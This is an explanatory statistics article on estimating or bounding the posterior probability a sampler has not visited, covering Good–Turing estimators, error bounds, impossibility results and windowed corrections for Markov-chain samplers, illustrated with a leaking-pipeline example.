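# Estimating how much posterior probability a sampler has left unexplored

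## The question and its terms

Bayesian inference weighs rival theories that could explain the same data. Each theory has a prior probability, which expresses how credible it was before the data arrived, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the theory is true. Bayes's rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they sum to 1 over all the theories. Each rescaled product is that theory's posterior probability.

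With a handful of theories, computing the posterior is simple arithmetic. Most practical problems have far too many theories to list, so statisticians use a sampler, a procedure that draws theories one at a time with frequencies meant to match the posterior. A sampler usually visits only some of the theories, and the missing mass is the total posterior probability of the rest. The problem is to estimate the missing mass, or bound it from above, using only the sampler's output. The oldest method dates from the Second World War, when Alan Turing and I. J. Good, working on the Enigma cipher, needed the probability of encountering something not in their sample.

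### Ten theories, six of them visited

Suppose that a pipeline leaks in one of its ten sections. Theory 1 puts the leak in section 1, theory 2 in section 2, and so on. The age of the pipe sets the priors, and the likelihood of each theory is the probability of the observed pressure readings if the leak were in that section. The product of prior and likelihood is the theory's weight. The sum of all the weights is the evidence, written Z, which statisticians also call the marginal likelihood and physicists the partition function. Dividing a weight by Z gives the posterior. With made-up numbers, and a sampler that has made twenty draws, the calculation looks like this:

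| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Weight | Posterior | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.30 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0 |
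| 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.100 | 1.00 | 20 |

The six visited theories have a combined weight of 0.084, called the found weight, V. The evidence, Z, is 0.100, so the missing mass is 1 − V/Z = 0.16, which is also the sum of the last four posteriors.

The posterior has two peaks along the pipe, a large one around section 3 and a small one at section 9, with very little probability at sections 7 and 8. Each peak is a mode, a region of high posterior probability separated from other such regions by a region of low probability. Modes matter because many samplers move in small steps. Twenty independent draws would all miss the last four sections only about 3% of the time, but a sampler that steps from one section to its neighbour has to cross sections 7 and 8 to find the second mode, and may stay to the left of them for a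 long time.

The hand calculation worked because the table lists every theory. Calculating Z requires all of them, while calculating V requires only those the sampler has visited. A common task is choosing which of 100 candidate variables help to explain some outcome. Each subset of the variables is a theory, so there are 2^100 theories, or about 10^30. A computer that weighed a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. *Efficient model exploration with the integrated nested Laplace approximation* (2026) calls estimating every model "unfeasible or simply impossible" when there are many.

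Dividing by V instead of Z assumes that the missing mass is zero, so it cannot measure that mass, whatever its merits for ranking theories. It gives theory 3 a probability of 0.030/0.084, or 0.36, when its true posterior is 0.30. *Inferences in Bayesian variable selection problems with large model spaces* (2011) compares this "re-normalized" method with the "empirical" one, which uses the frequency of visits (7 out of 20 for theory 3, or 0.35).

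### Number, probability and harm

Three separate claims are easy to confuse: the sampler has visited most of the theories, it has covered most of the probability, and nothing important is left.

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya and caught only one specimen each of 118 species. He asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring, and Fisher's answer was 75. That number gives little indication of how likely the next butterfly is to belong to a new species. The same distinction between number and probability applies to models. *Operations for Learning with Graphical Models* describes a case with perhaps 15 models whose posteriors are between 0.01 and 0.1, and several thousand more with posteriors from 0.001 down to 0.0000001. A sampler that found only the 15 would have missed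 nearly all the models, but how much probability it missed would depend on how small the other posteriors are. Three thousand of those models contribute 0.03 in total if each has a posterior of 0.00001, and 0.3 if each has 0.0001.

The estimators differ too. A standard estimate for the number of unseen species is the square of the number seen exactly once, divided by twice the number seen exactly twice. In the pipeline example, theories 1 and 6 appeared once and theory 5 appeared twice, so the estimate is 4/2 = 2 unseen theories, when there are actually four. The estimate errs low because the formula gives the smallest number consistent with the counts.

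Missing mass can be the same whether the sampler has missed many ultra-rare categories or a single fairly common one. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and instead studies the largest unseen probability, which in the pipeline is theory 9's 0.08.

The risk of harm can differ even when the number of unseen theories, the missing mass, and the predictions of the six visited theories are the same. Suppose an engineer proposes to restart the pump, and every theory gives a 0.01 chance of an explosion except one of the four unseen theories, which gives 0.9. The chance of an explosion averaged over the whole posterior is about 0.02 if the exception is theory 7 and about 0.08 if it is theory 9.

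Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) faced this gap between how much is unseen and how much it matters in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They collected short prompt fragments that improve a language model's performance on a task, estimated how many useful fragments their search had not yet found, and fitted a separate curve to predict the effect of the unseen ones. The curve predicted well up to eight fragments ahead. But they could not rule out an unseen fragment with an unusually large effect, and their attempt to model the extreme values directly failed.

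### Counting needs species

Whether a draw is new or repeats an earlier one depends on which draws count as the same. The literature calls each category of matching draws a species, a term borrowed from ecology. In the pipeline table, each species is a single theory, but a species could also be a cluster of similar theories or a whole mode.

*The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) defines the missing mass for a countable set as the total probability of the elements that do not appear among the draws. This definition fails if a theory is a point in a continuous space, such as the exact position of a leak. Each point then has probability zero, so the missing mass is always 1. The Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of singletons (species that appear exactly once) divided by the number of draws, fails in the same way. In a continuous space every draw is new and therefore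 a singleton, so the estimate is 1 whether the sampler has explored the whole space or only a small part of it.

Some grouping is therefore unavoidable, and the answer depends on it. For example, ten draws of the exact position of the leak in another pipeline might be 1.02, 1.07, 1.30, 1.41, 1.80, 2.08, 5.00, 5.08, 5.60 and 9.00 kilometres. Two draws are in the same cluster if they lie within a chosen distance of each other, or if a chain of other draws connects them with each step no longer than that distance.

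| Species | Number of species | Singletons | Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Fine clusters (within 0.1 km) | 8 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Coarse clusters (within 0.5 km) | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Modes (around 1.5, 5 and 9 km) | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |

Every row uses the same ten draws, and none is wrong, because each estimates a different probability. The second row estimates the chance that the next draw will land more than 100 metres from every earlier one, and the last estimates the chance that it will land in a region the sampler has never visited. The third row is the relevant one for a repair crew that digs 500-metre trenches. A crew that must place a clamp to the nearest metre has learnt very little from these draws. The last row also depends on a judgement, because ten draws cannot settle whether 5.00 and 5.60 belong to one mode or two.

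Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, makes the dependence explicit. He defines the missing mass at a distance r as the probability that the next draw falls farther than r from all earlier ones, and his version of the Good–Turing estimate is the share of draws that have no other draw within r. One of his examples is the chance that lightning will strike more than a given distance from every previous strike. Several results for true species become weaker in this setting because being within r of each other does not sort points into species. If r is 0.06, for example, 1.07 is within r of both 1.02 and 1.12, but those two are not within r of each other.

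People who simulate molecules met the problem in practice. Koukos and Glykos (2013), in *On the application of Good-Turing statistics to quantify convergence of biomolecular simulations*, cluster the shapes that a simulated protein takes and report a curve of estimated unseen probability against the distance threshold. Tsampazi and Glykos (2026), in *Quantifying the uncertainty of molecular dynamics simulations*, keep the curve but caution that Good–Turing statistics are strictly valid only for distinct objects, and a continuous trajectory has none until the analyst chooses a scale in space and time. A single figure for missing mass is hard to interpret without a definition of the species.

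### Two routes

The first way to estimate the missing mass is to count repeats. The more often a sampler draws theories it has already drawn, the less mass it has probably left unexplored. In the first pipeline, two of the twenty draws were singletons (theories drawn only once), so the Good–Turing estimate is 0.10, against a true value of 0.16. This method requires recognising when a theory has been drawn before, but not knowing any priors or likelihoods.

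The second route compares the found weight, V, with the total evidence, Z. It relies on what Braams (2026), in *Estimating the missing mass, partition function or evidence*, describes as revealed probability mass, meaning that a theory's weight can be computed exactly once it is drawn. (Braams uses "missing mass" for Z − V, before division by Z.) V is then known exactly, and the whole difficulty is in estimating Z by other means. Small errors in Z matter a great deal. In the pipeline, an estimate of Z that is 10% too low gives a missing mass of 0.07, and one that is 10% too high gives 0.24.

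The routes can also be combined. If we estimate from repeated draws that a tenth of the probability is missing, then V is nine tenths of Z, which gives an estimate of 0.093 for Z. When no draw repeats, as in a continuous space, this calculation gives no finite value for Z.

### Estimates and upper bounds

An estimate of the missing mass is meant to be close to the true value and may be above or below it. With an upper bound, the missing mass lies below the bound with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen by the analyst. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) restates this in terms of sample size, considering how many draws are needed for the missing mass to be below a given ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

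If none of 20 patients suffers a certain complication, the natural estimate of its probability is 0, but the "rule of three", which Colombi and colleagues take as their starting point, gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, here 0.15. The gap between estimate and bound is wider for the total missing mass. One of Maurer's bounds takes the share of draws that had not appeared before, which is 6/20 = 0.30 in the first pipeline, and adds a margin that depends on the number of draws. With independent draws and 95% confidence the margin is 0.55, so the bound is 0.85, compared with an estimate of 0.10 and a true value of 0.16. With 2,000 draws the margin would shrink to about 0.055.

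A cautious estimate of harm needs an upper bound on the unexplored probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories, one of which is right, though we don't know which. If the right theory is in the minority, averaging over all the theories can hide the danger, so the safe course is to use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. A sampler can only use the theories it has visited. In the pipeline example, the six visited theories put the chance of an explosion at 0.01. In the worst case every unseen theory predicts an explosion for certain, which makes the average 0.84 × 0.01 + 0.16, or about 0.17. Someone who used the estimate of 0.10 for the unexplored probability would calculate a worst case of 0.11 and wrongly treat it as the maximum. An estimate that is right on average is often too low, and in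 a safety calculation underestimates are the dangerous errors. An upper bound also limits the probability of each unseen theory, since none can have more than all of them together.

### What lies outside the hypothesis space

Every quantity above refers to a fixed list of theories, those with nonzero prior probability. If the pipeline does not leak and a faulty gauge produced the readings, a sampler could visit all ten theories, leaving zero missing mass, and the conclusion would still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues state that their harm bounds hold only if the true theory has nonzero prior weight. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, likewise argue for safety relative to the posterior, which they say can be mistaken because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior.

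Estimates based on counts are narrower still. Spangher and colleagues note that their estimates cover what their sampling process has not yet drawn but leave out what it could never find. If a theory has prior probability but the sampler cannot reach it, the theory belongs to the missing mass by definition, yet it does not affect the counts.

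## What Good–Turing proves for independent draws

The Good–Turing estimate came out of work on the German navy's Enigma machine. Part of each key was a three-letter sequence, which the operator picked from a book listing all such sequences in random order. People tend to open a book at the same pages, for instance where the binding has creased, so some sequences recurred often. Turing had a sample of sequences already used and wanted the probability that the current, unknown one was among them. The missing mass is one minus that probability. Good worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and published the method in 1953 with Turing's permission, as McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (2000).

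The method also works for a sampler that draws theories, provided the draws are independent and the analyst decides what counts as a species before looking at them. There can be any number of theories. Independence is a strong condition, and the estimate can fail badly when each draw depends on the one before.

### Leaving one draw out

The missing mass is the probability that one more draw would be a new species. Any of the n draws already made can stand in for that extra draw. If we set one aside, its species is absent from the other n − 1 only if the draw is a singleton, meaning its species was drawn exactly once. The share of the n draws that would have been new is therefore the number of singletons divided by n. Hsu (2025) sets out this argument in a single page in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*.

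The same argument gives the bias. Each check compares one draw with n − 1 others, so over many repeated samples the average estimate equals the average missing mass after n − 1 draws. One more draw can only lower the missing mass, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. A species with probability p stays unseen through n independent draws with probability (1 − p)^n. Summing over all species:

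- average missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)^n
- average estimate = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

On average, the Good–Turing estimate exceeds the unseen probability by Σ p²(1 − p)^(n−1). Berend and Kontorovich express this excess as the average total probability of the outcomes drawn exactly once, divided by n. That total lies between 0 and 1, so the average excess lies between 0 and 1/n.

In the pipeline example, the missing mass after twenty independent draws averages 0.111, and the estimate averages 0.118. This bias of 0.007 is well below the limit of 1/20. In the one sample shown in the table, however, the estimate was 0.10 and the missing mass was 0.16. Bias is a minor problem for this method, and most of the error comes from variation between samples.

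Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, show that the leave-one-out idea also works for other events that depend on the sample, whenever removing one draw rarely changes the event by much. For example, it can estimate the probability that the next draw has no neighbour among the earlier ones, under any definition of neighbour that the analyst fixes in advance. The mean squared error is then of order 1/n, as it is for true species.

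### How large the error can be

Mean squared error is the average squared gap between estimate and truth, and its square root gives a typical error. In *Improved Bounds for Minimax Risk of Estimating Missing Mass* (2018), Acharya, Bao and colleagues stated that Good–Turing's mean squared error is at most about 0.608/n for any distribution. They left out a full proof, which Skorski supplied in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021). The error is largest when there are about 1.17n equally likely species.

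Suppose a sampler makes 1,000 independent draws and finds 60 theories. It draws 20 once, 10 twice and the other 30 more often. The Good–Turing estimate is 20/1,000, or 2%. The worst-case typical error is the square root of 0.608/1,000, or 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

That figure is too pessimistic for this sample. The worst case for 1,000 draws has about 1,170 equally likely theories and a missing mass of about 43%, and it would produce more than 400 singletons. Acharya and colleagues start from a formula that depends on the expected counts. Apart from terms that vanish faster, the mean squared error is

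(1/n) × [2D/n + (S/n)(1 − S/n)]

where S is the expected number of species seen once and D the expected number seen twice. Putting in the observed 20 and 10 gives a typical error of about 0.6 points. An estimate of 2%, give or take 0.6, is a fair reading of the example. It is not a guarantee, because the observed counts are only rough guides to the expected ones.

Knowing a limit on the number of possible species also helps. With at most 100 possible theories and 1,000 draws, Skorski's formula gives a worst-case typical error of about 0.9 points. Berend and Kontorovich give a bound that needs no counts. With k possible species, the average missing mass after n draws is at most k/(2.718n), which is 0.4% for ten theories and 1,000 draws. For the 2^100 subsets in the variable-selection problem, the bound is useless because it is far above 1. With infinitely many possible species there is no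 general bound, and Berend and Kontorovich show that the average missing mass can fall arbitrarily slowly.

### Upper bounds that hold for every distribution

A typical error does not give an upper bound. McAllester and Schapire proved the first one for this estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is at most

estimate + 4.56 × √(ln(3/δ)/n)

With 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, the margin is 29 percentage points, so in the example the estimate is 2% but the upper bound is 31%.

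Two later lines of work reduce the margin. McAllester and Ortiz showed in 2003 that the missing mass differs from its average by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−nε²). Combining this with McAllester and Schapire's limit on how far the estimate fluctuates roughly halves the margin, to 15 points.

The other line of work uses Bernstein-type bounds, whose margins depend on how variable the quantity is as well as on n. In *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017) found that the spread of the missing mass above its average depends on the expected number of species seen at least twice. If that number is 40, as the example suggests, the missing mass after 1,000 draws has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its average by more than 2.5 percentage points. The 2003 inequality gives a margin of 6 points.

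Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, turned this kind of result into an explicit interval that uses only the observed counts. The table compares the 95% confidence margins to add to the estimate, in percentage points. The last column assumes the sampler has found 60 species in total, regardless of the number of draws.

| Draws | Bound from 2000 | With the 2003 inequality | Favaro and Naulet, 60 species found |
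|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 15 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.26 |

The first two margins shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 times as many draws make them 10 times smaller. The last shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n when the number of species stays fixed. For small samples it is no better than the others, and Favaro and Naulet describe their constants as slightly pessimistic. Ben-Hamou and colleagues have a tighter interval, but it applies when the number of draws is random (Poisson-distributed), and Favaro and Naulet doubt that it stays tight when the number is fixed.

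Splitting the sample often gives a much better bound than any of these. Feldman and colleagues note that the share of fresh draws landing outside the visited set accurately estimates the missing mass, and an analyst can set aside some of the existing draws to serve as fresh ones. Suppose that 16 of the last 500 draws fall outside the set of theories visited in the first 500. The last 500 draws are independent trials with an unknown chance of landing outside that set, so the ordinary 95% upper limit on the missing mass of the first 500 is just under 5%. The missing mass of the full 1,000 cannot be larger, so the bound holds for it too. The general bounds gave 17% or more.

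### A sample with no singletons

If every theory in the sample appears at least twice, the estimate is exactly zero. The missing mass need not be.

If a particular theory has posterior probability 0.3%, the chance that 1,000 independent draws all miss it is 0.997^1,000, or 5%. The chance is 37% for a theory with probability 0.1% and 90% for one with probability 0.01%. The chance of missing every theory in a group of a thousand that together have probability 0.3% is also 5%. By the rule of three, excluding a mass of p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p draws that all miss it, and n draws cannot exclude a mass much below 1/n. Excluding a particular theory with a probability of one in a million would take about three million independent draws that all miss it.

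This calculation applies to a theory that the analyst names in advance. The figure is worse when, as in practice, nobody knows which theory is missing. Suppose 143 theories are equally likely, each with a probability of about 0.7%. A sample of 1,000 draws has no singletons about 40% of the time, and about one in eight of those samples misses at least one theory. The Good–Turing estimate is then 0, but the missing mass is at least 0.7%. Any particular theory is very unlikely to be absent, but there are 143 that could be.

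The same reasoning limits how probable a single unseen theory can be. At most 125 theories can have a probability of 0.8% or more, because probabilities sum to 1. The chance that 1,000 draws miss a given one of these is at most about 0.0003, so the chance that they miss any of them is at most about 4%. With 95% confidence, no single unseen theory has a probability above 0.8%, whatever the distribution. McAllester and Schapire use a similar threshold in one of their proofs, and Favaro and Naulet's bound contains a logarithm of n for much the same reason.

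Splitting the sample also works for the total missing mass. If the last 500 draws all repeat values from the first 500, the missing mass is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. McAllester and Schapire's bound gives 29% for the same data, because its margin does not depend on the number of singletons.

### Why small missing masses resist estimation

An absolute error of 0.5 percentage points matters little when the missing mass is 20%, but it is 500 times the missing mass when that mass is 0.001%. Relative error, the gap between estimate and truth as a fraction of the truth, is therefore the better measure when the missing mass is small. Favaro and Naulet illustrate this with an estimator that always returns zero. Its absolute error shrinks towards zero as draws accumulate, because the missing mass does, but its relative error stays at 100%.

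No estimator has a small relative error for every distribution. For example, a sampler might return the same theory 1,000 times when one other theory exists, with probability either one in a million or one in a billion. Either way, the chance of this sample is above 99.9%. From this sample, the estimator gives the same answer in both cases, so in at least one of them it is wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Favaro and Naulet prove more generally that for any estimator, any sample size of at least two and any tolerance below 100%, some distribution makes the relative error exceed the tolerance with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

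A weaker guarantee would be that, for a fixed distribution, the relative error eventually becomes small as the draws continue, even if nobody can say when. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator achieves even this for every distribution.

Their construction starts from theories with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It keeps the first and splits each later one into a pair of theories, one with a quarter of the probability and the other with three quarters, in an order that can vary from pair to pair. Take two such distributions that agree on all the early pairs but have opposite orders in one later pair, whose total probability is p. Suppose the sample contains every theory up to and including the first member of that pair and nothing beyond it. The missing mass is then the probability of the second member plus that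 of everything after the pair, which also totals p. For the same sample, the missing mass is therefore 3p/4 + p = 7p/4 in one distribution and p/4 + p = 5p/4 in the other, a ratio of 7 to 5.

Mossel and Ohannessian show that such samples keep occurring at ever larger n, with a probability that never falls below 0.0002. For any estimator, they can then choose the order of each pair so that the estimator keeps failing. The failures their proof guarantees are rare and small, though they say they made little effort to improve the constants. The result holds even for estimators designed for this family of distributions.

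Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, found a shorter proof that also gives a better sense of the size of the problem. They draw the distribution itself at random from a Dirichlet process, a standard model in Bayesian statistics whose probabilities fall off roughly geometrically. The missing mass after n draws then has an exact posterior, which in the simplest version of the model is close to an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. The middle 90% of that posterior runs from about 0.05/n to 3/n, a factor of about 60. More draws do not narrow this ratio, even for an analyst who knows exactly how the distribution arose.

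### Heavy tails

The impossibility comes from light-tailed distributions, whose rarer theories quickly become negligible. It does not arise for heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare theories are so numerous that their combined probability stays substantial. Good–Turing's relative error shrinks to zero if the expected number of singletons grows without limit as n grows, a condition Mossel and Ohannessian take from Ben-Hamou and colleagues.

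The reason is that the estimate is a count, and a count that averages 400 typically varies by about 5%, while one that averages 1.4 varies by nearly its own size. The table shows the expected number of singletons, with the expected missing mass in brackets, for two distributions. In the first, each theory is half as probable as the one before, and in the second, the jth theory has a probability proportional to 1/j².

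| Draws | Each half the one before | Proportional to 1/j² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 (0.14%) | 22 (2.2%) |
| 100,000 | 1.4 (0.0014%) | 219 (0.22%) |
| 10,000,000 | 1.4 (0.000014%) | 2,190 (0.022%) |

In the light-tailed column the number of singletons never grows, so the estimate is as noisy after ten million draws as after a thousand. But the missing mass falls much faster there, so a light tail helps if the only goal is to make the unexplored probability small.

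Good–Turing improves slowly for heavy tails. Ayed and colleagues consider probabilities that fall off as j^(−1/α), with α between 0 and 1, and show that the relative error of Good–Turing shrinks like n^(−α/2). No estimator has a faster rate across all such distributions. For the last column α is 1/2, so halving the relative error takes 16 times as many draws. Favaro and Naulet add that the error shrinks for each heavy-tailed distribution taken alone, but no number of draws is enough for all of them at once without stronger assumptions about the tail.

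A reliable assumption about the distribution's shape can also make accurate estimates possible without a heavy tail. Mossel and Ohannessian show that if the probabilities are known to fall by a constant factor from one theory to the next, one can estimate that factor from the draws and use it to compute the missing mass, with a relative error that shrinks to zero as the number of draws grows. For a posterior, this knowledge would have to come from the problem itself or from the known weights of the theories already drawn. An analyst cannot confirm from counts alone that the unseen part of the tail follows the same pattern as the seen part.

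These results limit estimates more than upper bounds. An upper bound only has to be at least as large as the unexplored probability, and the split-sample bound holds for every distribution, light-tailed or not. But counting cannot give a bound much below 1/n. If a safety case requires the unexplored probability to be under one in a million, a thousand independent draws cannot establish that, even with a better formula for the same counts.

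### Later estimators

No estimator can improve much on Good–Turing in the worst case. Acharya and colleagues proved that every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least about 0.570/n, compared with 0.608/n for Good–Turing. A better estimator could therefore reduce the worst-case typical error by at most about 3%, which with 1,000 draws means from 2.47 percentage points to 2.39. The researchers suspect that Good–Turing is not quite optimal. An analyst who knows that all species are equally likely can reach the 0.570 figure by estimating the number of species and calculating the missing mass from that estimate.

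Gains on less extreme distributions can be larger. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, wrote the average missing mass as an exact series in the expected numbers of species seen once, twice and so on, plus a remainder that is usually minute. Good–Turing is the first term. Using the whole series gives an estimator with almost no bias, but they found its variance too high for practical use. Removing the bias also gains little. In the example with 20 singletons and 10 theories seen twice, the second term changes the estimate from 2% to 1.998%. McAllester and Schapire had already noted that such a correction is not a significant improvement, because most of the error comes from variance.

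Lee and Böhme therefore searched for estimators with a small total error. The average missing mass has many equivalent formulas, each of which suggests a different estimator. A genetic algorithm starts from one formula, rewrites it at random, uses the sample to estimate the mean squared error of each variant, and keeps the best. When there were at least as many draws as species, the estimators it found beat Good–Turing in over 96% of runs. Their mean squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's, which makes their typical error about a tenth smaller.

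The Good–Turing method also estimates the total probability of the species seen exactly once, exactly twice and so on. Painsky (2022), in *Convergence Guarantees for the Good-Turing Estimator*, derived exact worst-case guarantees for these estimates, along with a convergence rate that holds for any chosen set of them simultaneously.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) addresses small samples in which most species are singletons. Its method pulls the Good–Turing estimate towards 0.5, and pulls harder when singletons make up more of the observed probability. In the paper's worked example, 15 answers from a language model to one question fall into six groups by meaning, three of them singletons. Good–Turing gives 0.200 and the corrected estimate is 0.204, where the true value was set at 0.21. Across the paper's synthetic experiments, the method roughly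 matched Good–Turing, with its largest gains on long-tailed distributions and some losses on mixtures of a few dominant species with a diffuse tail. With the paper's settings, an estimate of 2% becomes at most 2.2%. For a sample without singletons, where an underestimate is hardest to notice, the estimate stays at zero, because the formula multiplies the log-odds of the estimate by a constant and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity.

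Feldman and colleagues consider an analyst who cares only about the missing mass in one region, such as the theories that predict an explosion. If the analyst chooses the region before sampling, the number of singletons inside it divided by n estimates that mass with a mean squared error of order 1/n. Choosing the region after seeing the draws can ruin the estimate. In an extreme case, the analyst could draw a boundary that excludes all 20 singletons but includes most of the unseen theories, and the estimate for the region would be zero.

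The estimate remains accurate if the region comes from a simple enough family or depends only weakly on the sample. For a family with VC dimension d, a standard measure of how flexibly a family of sets can separate points, the mean squared error with n draws is of order d·log(n/d)/n. With 1,000 draws, a region bounded by one threshold on a single variable is easily simple enough for an accurate estimate, but a region that the analyst has shaped around individual draws is not.

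## What changes when the draws come from a Markov chain

Every bound so far assumes independent draws, which most posterior samplers do not produce. They run a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state is drawn using only the current one. In the Metropolis algorithm, a common design, the sampler proposes a small change to its current theory and compares the weights of the new and current theories. It always accepts a new theory with a larger weight, and accepts one with a smaller weight with probability equal to the new weight divided by the current one. If it rejects the proposal, the current theory counts again as the next draw. The rule uses only a ratio of weights, so the evidence Z cancels. In the long run, the chain visits each theory in proportion to its posterior probability.

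The drawback of a Markov chain is that neighbouring draws resemble each other. Twenty independent draws from the pipeline posterior would include section 9 about 81% of the time. A Metropolis chain that starts at section 3 and can only move to an adjacent section reaches section 9 within twenty steps about 2.5% of the time.

The mixing time T measures how long this dependence lasts. It is the smallest number of steps after which, from any starting state, the probability of any event is within 1/4 of its posterior probability.

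With independent draws, the missing mass is also the probability that the next draw will be new. For a Markov chain these are different quantities, because the next step may be almost certain to land on a theory already sampled even if most of the posterior probability lies elsewhere.

### A chain that mostly stays put

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) gives a simple example in which Good–Turing fails. A chain samples from k equally probable theories. At each step it draws a fresh theory from the posterior with probability p and otherwise stays where it is, so it makes only about np fresh draws in n steps. If p is at most 1/4 and k is at least a certain multiple of n, the missing mass averages at least 3/4.

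The Good–Turing estimate averages at most p, because a singleton must differ from the draw just before it and the chain moves with probability at most p. The average error is therefore at least 1/2. The error is at least 1/4 in at least one run out of 16, and longer runs do not improve this if the number of theories grows in proportion to their length.

For example, with 10,000 theories, 1,000 steps and p = 0.01, the chain visits about 11 theories, so the missing mass is about 99.9%. A theory is a singleton only if the chain leaves it on the step after arriving. This is so rare that almost nine runs in ten have no singletons, and the estimate in those runs is zero.

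Good–Turing still works for some chains. Chandra, Thangaraj and Rajaraman (2024), in *How Good Is Good-Turing for Markov Samples?*, studied chains by the rank of their transition matrix, the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another. Independent draws have rank 1 because every row of the table is the same. For rank 2, they proved that the mean squared error still falls in proportion to 1/n. In their experiments, the error fell more slowly for chains of higher rank.

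### Leaving out a window

The leave-one-out argument fails because near-copies of the omitted draw remain in the sample. Pananjady and colleagues remove those too. For each draw, their estimator, Windowed Good–Turing (WingIt), ignores that draw and all others within a window of fewer than τ steps before or after it, then checks whether the draw's species appears in the rest of the run. The estimate is the share of draws whose species does not appear there. With τ = 1, this is the ordinary Good–Turing estimate.

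Suppose a chain makes twelve steps and visits theories A, A, A, B, B, C, C, C, A, A, D, D. No theory appears exactly once, so Good–Turing gives zero. With a window of τ = 3, the count is:

| Theory | Steps | Draws with no match outside the window |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 and 9–10 | 0 |
| B | 4–5 | 2 |
| C | 6–8 | 3 |
| D | 11–12 | 2 |

The estimate is 7/12, or 0.58. The chain made five visits, three of them to theories it visited only once, so treating each visit as a single draw would give a similar figure, 0.60. WingIt does not require the analyst to identify visits, which is difficult when a chain wanders among similar theories instead of staying at one. It is also fast, because a draw counts if and only if the first and last appearances of its species both lie inside the window. Thinning, a method used in molecular simulation, deals with the same problem by discarding all but widely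 spaced draws, while WingIt uses every draw.

### How the error depends on mixing time

Pananjady and colleagues proved that if the window is long enough, about T × log(n/T) steps, the mean squared error of WingIt is at most a constant times

(T/n) × log(n/T)

The number of theories does not appear in this bound. Apart from the logarithm, it has the same form as the bound for independent draws, with n/T in place of n. A run of 100,000 steps with a mixing time of 1,000 is therefore roughly equivalent to 100 independent draws, for which the worst-case typical error of Good–Turing is about 8 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the theorem does not give the value of its constant.

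Pananjady and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Chandra, Thangaraj and Rajaraman, who showed that on sticky chains like the one above, every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least a constant times T/n. WingIt's worst-case error is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

*Next-token functional estimation* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2026) removes the logarithm for a different target, the chance that the next draw is new. Because the sample includes the draws just before the next one, the paper's estimator uses a window that covers only the steps after each draw. Its worst-case mean squared error is at most about 162T/n, plus terms that soon become negligible. For any estimator, that error is at least T/(1024n) if the run lasts at least two mixing times. The upper bound guarantees a typical error of 10 percentage points only after about 16,000 mixing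 times, while the lower bound does not rule out the same accuracy after two, so the run length a given chain needs could be anywhere in between.

Analysts often group theories into clusters or modes, and the resulting sequence of groups is usually not itself a Markov chain. Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2025), in *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency*, extended the method to any process whose dependence decays exponentially, which includes many of these sequences. They estimate the total probability of the species seen never, once, twice and so on, using WingIt for rare species and observed frequencies for common ones. Ignoring logarithms, the combined error is at most of order √T/n^(1/6), so halving this bound takes 64 times as many draws. For a continuous quantity on a line, the 2026 paper also covers the probability that the next draw will land more than a chosen distance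 from every earlier one.

### Simulated chains and a novel

Pananjady and colleagues tested WingIt on sticky chains with 1.2n equally likely theories for a run of n steps. When the chain has an even chance of staying or drawing afresh, the missing mass is about 0.66 at any n. The average estimate for long runs can be calculated from the definition of the chain:

| Window τ | Average estimate |
|---|---|
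| 1 (Good–Turing) | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.66 |

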